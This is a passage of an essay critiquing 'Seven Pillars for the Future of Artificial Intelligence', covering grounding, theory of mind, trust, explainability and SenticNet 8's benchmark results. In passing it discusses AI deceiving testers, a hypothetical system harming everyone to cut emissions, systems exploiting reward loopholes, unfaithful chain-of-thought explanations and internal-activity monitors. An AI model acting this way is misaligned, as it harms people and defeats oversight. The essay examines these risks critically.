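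Cambria and colleagues also suggest giving AI a body or a simulated world. They consider robots promising but still limited to basic experiences such as handling objects. In a virtual world, AI could learn social common sense from how people interact, and physical common sense, such as that nobody can walk through walls. A system might also turn a story into a simulation as it reads, to track causes and effects. SenticNet 8 does this with two-dimensional symbols, and its designers hope to move to three-dimensional scenes.

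A simulation could catch some mistakes, such as having Ben ride away on a bicycle he no longer has. But a simulated apple has only the properties someone programmed into it, and a scene built from a sentence repeats any misreading of that sentence. If a system wrongly inferred that a weekend of car shopping ended in a purchase, its simulation would include the new car.

Which systems have symbols at all is also less clear than the article implies. The open questions in *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, include what counts as a symbol and whether LLMs are already neurosymbolic.

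### The octopus on the telegraph line

Cambria and colleagues also have a more general argument that LLMs cannot understand language, which they take from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). It has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where M is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression to an intent. "Open the window!" goes with the wish that the listener open the window, and so might "It's stuffy in here". Understanding means working out i from e.
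2. LLMs train on expressions alone.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.
4. Therefore LLMs do not understand language.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. The octopus manages small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

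Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give much better advice. The web is full of advice about bears, so a model could repeat some of it without understanding it. But chatbots also often give useful answers to problems that nobody has written about before. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of this kind. If current models keep passing such tests, either models can learn more from text than Bender and Koller thought, or current models are also learning from something other than text.

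One could challenge the first premise with inferential-role semantics, the philosophical view that the meaning of an expression lies at least partly in what follows from it. Understanding "seventeen" largely means knowing that it comes after sixteen, is odd, and is prime, all of which a model can learn from text. SenticNet's definition of BUY fits this view rather well, since it explains the word by what follows from a purchase. Bender and Koller reply that links between words and other language-like structures leave out the main function of language, which is to convey intents. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks inference is the whole of meaning. But if inference is only part of meaning, LLMs could have partial understanding, and the article goes too far in saying that they "necessarily" lack the relevant intentionality.

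The second premise was already doubtful when the article appeared, because GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on images too. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the most powerful models now process images, audio or video, and that developers fine-tune them on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller explicitly accept that a model could learn meaning from text plus other data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend.

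Bender and Koller make a similar concession about computer code. They had argued that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, could not learn to execute one, because the text of a program doesn't show what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also contains unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests could provide partial grounding, but only if the learner's designers had equipped it to recognise them. Developers now go further and reward models during training for answers that a computer can check, including working code.

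A defender of the article could argue that these additions are small compared with the amount of training text. Xu and colleagues take roughly this view of human feedback, because developers penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained version. Ratings also show which answer people preferred, but not always what they meant by the question. These objections concern how much grounding the models have, whereas the four-step argument works only if they have none.

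The third premise does not account for the evidence of intentions in text. If "Can you reach the salt?" is followed by "Here you go", the reply shows that the question was a request. Bender and Koller answer that more text will not help, because people constantly form new intentions and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus cannot generalise from the replies it has seen. Keller and Eisenmann argue that people misunderstand how optimisation works if they conclude that an LLM merely memorises because its training task is simple.

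Bender and Koller say it would seem to contradict their argument if a translation program trained on two languages separately, with no paired sentences, matched one trained on pairs. But they add that their argument would then imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A sceptic could say this about almost any task that an LLM does well, so the conclusion is very difficult to test.

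Cambria and colleagues also suggest that hallucinations can result when the training data do not directly link expressions to intents. Many hallucinations don't fit this explanation. If someone asks a chatbot when Malala Yousafzai was born and it gives the wrong year, it has correctly identified what the person wanted but got the fact wrong. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the truth about the world.

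### Beliefs, goals and a steak recipe

The article's sixth pillar, intention awareness, applies the same concern with intent to a system's users. It means modelling what people believe, want and are trying to do. Cambria and colleagues contrast it with situation awareness, which covers the positions, movements and other features of people and objects in a setting, and cite a 2013 article by Howard and Cambria on the difference. In home automation, for example, a motion sensor can detect that someone is in the kitchen at three in the morning, but whether the system should turn on a dim light, start the coffee or call the police depends on why the person is there.

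Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to track other people's mental states. In the classic test, a false-belief story, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. To predict where the character will look, a child has to realise that the character still believes the object is where they left it.

According to Keller and Eisenmann's overview, GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief stories in a study by Strachan and colleagues (2024), but those stories may have been in its training data. On new tasks by Z. Chen and colleagues (2024), it scored about 10 percentage points below people. On 40 new false-belief tasks by Kosinski (2024), it did about as well as six-year-olds.

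Models did worse when the stories were changed slightly. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character would be fooled. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of the errors on such stories disappeared when they stated the implications of the changes, such as that people can see through a transparent bag. The models could apparently represent beliefs but made mistakes about them because they had too little knowledge of the physical world. This is some of the best evidence for making grounding the central pillar.

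Newer models do better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports how models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer performed on the standard tests. The researchers also wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that the models could not rely on memory. The reasoning models coped consistently better with altered stories and wording. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer rather than acquired a new kind of social reasoning. The difference may not matter much to a user. A bigger limitation is that the stories supply all the relevant facts, whereas a real request may be only six words long and leave many of those facts out.

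"Seven Pillars for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" also criticizes AI models for giving "one-fits-all" answers that ignore users' beliefs, goals and preferences. This criticism was too strong even in 2023, since a chatbot could already use what a user had told it earlier in the conversation. It is clearly out of date now that ChatGPT and its main competitors can remember details from one conversation to the next.

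An assistant can remember a user's preferences without understanding the user's intentions. Suppose it has stored that a user is vegetarian, and the user asks for a steak recipe. If the assistant relies on the profile, it might suggest grilled cauliflower, but if it considers why a vegetarian would want the recipe, it might guess that the user is cooking for a guest, or ask. Cambria and colleagues recommend user profiling as a fallback when theory of mind is not possible, which seems the right order of priority.

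### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Cambria and colleagues give a much more dramatic reason for intention awareness. They warn that an AI without a model of basic human beliefs, desires and intentions might accidentally wipe out humanity while trying to solve climate change. Better understanding would help if the system took the request literally because it did not know people wanted to survive. But any current chatbot can explain why killing everyone to solve climate change is unacceptable, and the harder problem is making a system act on this knowledge.

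Suppose a system chooses between plans with the formula

score = emissions cut − w × harm to people,

where w is the weight it gives to harm. One plan cuts emissions by 90% and harms nobody. Another cuts them by 100% by killing everyone. If w is zero, the system picks the second plan, even if it predicts perfectly that people would object. A better model of what people want makes the estimate of harm more accurate, but it doesn't change w. That depends on the goals the system acquired in training and on whether people can still stop it.

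Theory of mind can make a system with bad goals more dangerous. Keller and Eisenmann point out that deliberate deception requires understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, and they cite evidence that GPT-4 could already use deceptive strategies in test scenarios. A system that understood people well but gave no weight to harming them would be better at persuading them that its plan was safe.

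## Trustworthiness and explainable AI

If an AI system can persuade people that a bad plan is safe, they need a way to tell whether the system deserves their trust. Trustworthiness is the last of the seven pillars. Cambria and colleagues give two accounts of trust and prefer the more elaborate one.

### Two accounts of trust

Suppose a pharmacist is considering using a program to translate a tablet's dosage instructions into Polish. On the simpler account, the pharmacist (A) trusts the program (B) if and only if m ≥ n, where m is the probability A assigns to B doing the job properly and n is the lowest probability A will accept. If the pharmacist puts the chance of a correct translation at 0.97 but requires 0.99, the pharmacist doesn't trust the program with this task. The pharmacist might still trust it to translate the shop's opening hours, for which 0.9 would be enough.

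Cambria and colleagues write that LLMs will arguably meet the threshold, "given the twin phenomena of hallucination and behavioral drift". The sentence is probably missing a "not", since making things up or changing from month to month should lower m. They begin the next sentence with "In any case" and argue that trust takes more than meeting a threshold, which makes sense if they have just said that LLMs won't meet it.

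Hallucination also lowers m only for people who know about it. A pharmacist who has never heard of the problem may put m at 0.999 and trust the program completely. The threshold theory therefore describes when people trust something but doesn't establish when they should.

The article's preferred account is a relation with five places, R(A, B, φ, ψ, G):

| Symbol | Meaning | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
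| A | The one who trusts | The pharmacist |
| B | The one A trusts | The translation program |
| φ | An action for B to perform | Translating the dosage instructions |
| ψ | A relevant attribute that A may judge B to have or lack | Marking phrases that could mean two things |
| G | The goal that makes φ desirable | The patient takes the right dose |

Cambria and colleagues define trustworthiness this way, but in the next sentence they describe trust, as a mental state that A holds toward B. The relation comes from Chen, the philosopher among them, whose *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) gave it only four places, without ψ, and used it for trust. Chen called trust and trustworthiness "categorically distinct", because trust is in the mind of A and trustworthiness is a quality of B. Adding ψ doesn't turn trust into trustworthiness, since ψ is something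 that A judges to be present. A pharmacist who reads no Polish might believe that a program was finding the ambiguous phrases when it was marking phrases at random.

The five places also don't specify when the relation holds. Chen's paper makes clear that a theory of trust has to add conditions, but the 2023 article adds only a rule for comparing systems. If one system has more of every relevant attribute than another, people have some reason to trust it more, other things being equal. The rule doesn't apply when one system gives better explanations and the other makes fewer mistakes.

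One condition Chen considers is that A must expect something *of* B, not just expect it to happen. People are disappointed when a computer loses a file, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. Some philosophers conclude that people rely on machines but don't trust them, and Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* argues against applying trust and trustworthiness to AI at all. Chen thinks trust in AI can make sense, partly because a system with sensors might have rudimentary intentional states, meaning states that are about things in the world. This is in some tension with the later article, which denies that LLMs have the relevant intentionality, though a model trained only on text would lack the sensors.

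Chen more cautiously suggests demanding trustworthiness from the whole "ecosystem" of companies, engineers and users. This seems sensible for the pharmacy, because if the program gets a dose wrong, its maker, unlike the program, can answer for the mistake.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

The article's main examples of ψ are explainability and interpretability. It defines explainability as a model's ability to describe how it reached a decision, so that a user can correct the output or the model itself. Interpretability lets users understand the model's inner workings, for example by showing which inputs affect the output most. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes a different, traditional usage, in which a model is interpretable if it is simple enough to understand directly, and explainability covers the methods people need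 to understand other models. Under that usage, finding the most important inputs to a deep network is explainability rather than interpretability.

Cambria and colleagues also want to evaluate explanations for plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it acceptable, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation cites low income. The applicant may well believe it, but an auditor could show that it is unfaithful by changing only the postcode and getting a different decision. A printout of every multiplication in the network would be faithful, but it wouldn't help the applicant understand the decision.

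An earlier survey shows how easily a system can be explainable without being trustworthy. *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its ideal of explainable AI (XAI) with an imaginary conversation with a system that classifies job adverts. When a user asks why it ignored the word "senior", the system answers that the word is too general. It gives a data scientist a statistical reason, and it tells its developer that "senior" is on a list of words to ignore. The survey presents this as tailoring explanations to the audience, but only the developer learns about the list, which someone would have to edit if ignoring "senior" was a mistake. The survey also cites research in which natural language made explanations seem more trustworthy and helped to win users' acceptance, an effect that could benefit false explanations as much as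 true ones.

Chen had noticed a similar problem with robots. People tend to trust faces that look happy or babyish, so a designer could get people to trust a robot by giving it such a face, without making it more reliable. Chen prefers to reward a system during training when the people who depend on it think well of it. But people can also think well of a system because its explanations are agreeable, and Chen concedes that a system might exploit loopholes in its reward.

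### Whether trust requires understanding

The article also compares LLMs to parrots and says that people would not find an LLM's linguistic behaviour trustworthy, however appropriate its answers, unless it understood language. It then uses the argument about form and meaning to conclude that LLMs don't understand language.

People trust a pocket calculator with their taxes even though it doesn't understand numbers. They can because arithmetic has exact rules, the manufacturer can test the device against them, and a faulty model would soon get a bad reputation. Cambria and colleagues could fairly reply that they were talking about language, which has no such rules, and that a translator who understands the instructions can handle a sentence nobody has tested. On this view, understanding is valuable because it makes a system reliable in new situations, so a system that was reliable in them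 for some other reason would do just as well.

Nor is understanding sufficient. If the bank's model understood language and people perfectly, it would give the rejected applicant a better excuse.

The clearest counterexample is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. Nobody had to explain how Claude works or decide whether it understands prime numbers. Mathematicians do have to trust the checking software and confirm that the statement it checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but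 neither requires trusting Claude.

Many mathematicians, however, want more than a correct answer. Two months earlier, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, had published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. Solving problems, they wrote, is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to work out together what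 AI proofs mean, as they already do with human ones.

Whether the Lean check is enough depends on the goal G in Chen's relation. It is enough if the goal is to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the goal is to know why it is true, 17 million checked lines may not help much. A mathematician has good reason to want an explanation of why, but it would explain the mathematics rather than the model.

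No tool checks translated dosage instructions the way Lean checks proofs. The pharmacist can ask a Polish speaker or look at how the program has done on similar texts, but these options take time or leave some doubt. The article's demand for understanding and explanation is most reasonable in cases like this, where the answer is hard to check directly.

### SenticNet 8 against ChatGPT

SenticNet 8 comes closest to testing the alternative that Cambria and colleagues propose. They describe it as more accurate than ChatGPT and three other systems, and as "fully interpretable, trustworthy, and explainable." The three other systems are RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT; word2vec, which averages ready-made word embeddings; and bag of words, which only counts words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column, calculated from the group sizes in the test data, gives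 the score for always choosing the more common answer.

| Task | SenticNet 8 | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word2vec | Bag of words | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 88.8 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
| Openness | 67.9 | 46.6 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 66.0 | 57.4 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Extraversion | 63.2 | 55.2 | 66.1 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
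| Agreeableness | 67.9 | 44.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| Neuroticism | 64.5 | 47.3 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| Suicide-related posts | 99.3 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 66.7 |

SenticNet 8 scored 88.80% on the sentiment test and ChatGPT scored 85.51%, a difference of about 12 of the 359 tweets. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 3.3-point difference itself. A better test would compare the systems tweet by tweet, but the paper reports only overall scores. The prompt also let ChatGPT answer "neutral", although every tweet was either positive or negative.

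The lead on the 496 suicide-related posts (99.34% against 92.71%) is too large to be chance. But the labels come from the Reddit forum where each post appeared, so posts from "SuicideWatch" and "depression" count as suicidal and posts from "teenagers" do not. A post about depression by someone with no thought of suicide would therefore be mislabeled, and ChatGPT would be marked wrong for classifying it correctly. A system trained on posts from these forums can learn how people write in each one. RoBERTa had this training and scored 97.43%, while ChatGPT was given only the question.

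The paper doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, but it was almost certainly the one that OpenAI released on 30 January 2023, before GPT-4. Amin, Cambria and Schuller (2023) had used that version with the same prompts and test sets in *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* Cutting off the second decimal of the seven ChatGPT scores in SenticNet 8 gives the scores they reported. The 2024 paper also repeats their explanation for the small samples, that people could only type questions into ChatGPT by hand. This was no longer true. By August 2023, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023), including Cambria, had sent questions to GPT-4 automatically for *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, using test sets that included 2,500 tweets and 2,345 suicide-related posts. They found GPT-4 strong on many tasks related to sentiment and emotion. SenticNet 8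 therefore beat an older model than the one Cambria had already helped evaluate.

The personality results have a more basic problem. Besides accuracy, the paper reports average recall, which is the mean of the percentages correct in the two groups, people who score high on a trait and people who score low. If w is the share of cases in the first group, and r₁ and r₂ are the fractions correct in each group, then

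accuracy = w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂

average recall = (r₁ + r₂) / 2.

Accuracy and average recall differ by (w − ½)(r₁ − r₂), where w is the first group's share of the cases and r₁ and r₂ are the recalls for the two groups. Since r₁ and r₂ can be at most 1 apart, the difference can't exceed the distance between w and ½. For conscientiousness, the groups have 286 and 223 cases, so w is 0.562 and the largest possible difference is 6.2 points. The paper reports an accuracy of 65.97% and an average recall of 79.92%, almost 14 points apart. Both figures can't be correct for groups of these sizes, because SenticNet 8 would have to classify 193% of one group and −33% of the other correctly.

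The recall figures for the other four traits are impossible too. The differences for extraversion and neuroticism are also over the limit, and the figures for openness and agreeableness would require more than 100% correct in the smaller group. Perhaps the recall figures come from a different test set or use a different formula, but as printed they can't describe the test in the paper. The accuracy figures are possible but unimpressive. SenticNet 8 is only 2.5 points better on openness, and 1.1 on agreeableness, than giving the same answer every time. The data may be at fault, because people had judged each speaker's personality from a video and the systems were given only a transcript.

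The claim that SenticNet 8 is trustworthy rests on the confidence score it gives with each answer. The 2023 article warns that such a score is pointless if based on the wrong parameters. The RoBERTa system could also supply one, since its last layer produces a number between 0 and 1. Cambria and colleagues also write that they do not claim SenticNet 8 has the required level of language understanding. By the article's own standard, SenticNet 8's linguistic behaviour isn't trustworthy either.

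The claim to interpretability is stronger but incomplete. A user can see which primitive has replaced a word, such as BUY(x) for "purchase", and the classifier works from the replaced text. But the classifier is a neural network, and the substitution step learns to favour primitives that make the correct sentiment more likely, so it might choose one that helps the classifier over one that better captures what the writer meant. Cambria and colleagues also write the primitives' symbolic definitions by hand. They consider this manageable because they need to write each definition only once, and only for emotionally charged concepts, but they accept that a general system would need to generate definitions automatically.

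### Explaining a model after the fact

According to the article, after-the-fact methods may not be the best way to make AI trustworthy, because they "simply find correlations" between a model's inputs and outputs. That description is too harsh for some of these methods. Changing an applicant's postcode and rerunning the model is an experiment that shows whether the postcode affects the output, though not how. Researchers can also experiment on a model's internals, as Anthropic did in its antonym test on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

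Asking an LLM to write out its reasoning is easier but less reliable. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that the written steps do not faithfully reflect the model's computation, and cites *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin and colleagues. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent argument for each. At least one argument had to be wrong, and a reader who saw only that one might have found it convincing.

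Reading a model's internal activity directly avoids relying on what it writes, but is hard to do completely. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team was turning from full explanations of neural networks toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These translations also need testing for faithfulness, since they can be fluent but misleading, as a model's own explanations can.

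This gives the article some support, and Yang reaches a similar conclusion. Yang notes that even when researchers can find the right information inside a model, they often fail to make the model act on it. Yang would rather build in readable checkpoints. For example, a customer-service system could state a refund amount as an explicit value that a person could inspect and change before the system paid it. But Yang admits that most neurosymbolic systems are small and confined to one kind of task, and that nobody has built a set of symbols as broad as an LLM's coverage. The Cyc project, a long-running attempt to build one, began in the 1980s.

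There is also little evidence about whether symbolic explanations help the people who receive them. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain deep learning. They found that the studies evaluated their methods in very different ways and seldom tested them on people.

### Human command, audits and regulation

The article ends with proposals that don't depend on solving these problems. Cambria and colleagues want people to stay "in the loop", where they can correct individual outputs, and "in command", where they decide how to use a system and can overrule it. They also call for regular audits for bias and errors, design guidelines that protect privacy and fairness, and enforceable limits on the use of AI. Human review has limits, since a pharmacist who doesn't read Polish can approve a translation without noticing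 its mistakes. Audits are easier to defend because they can find bias and errors even if nobody can explain the system.

Some of this is now law. The EU's AI Act sets transparency and human-oversight requirements for high-risk systems. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as The Paypers notes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

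Cambria and colleagues warn that without good engineering, AI could end up like plastic, which made life easier and now threatens our existence. The comparison supports their case for regulation better than their case against black boxes. Chemists understand plastic well, but it still became a problem because people made and threw away so much of it. An AI system that anyone could understand might still do harm in the same way.
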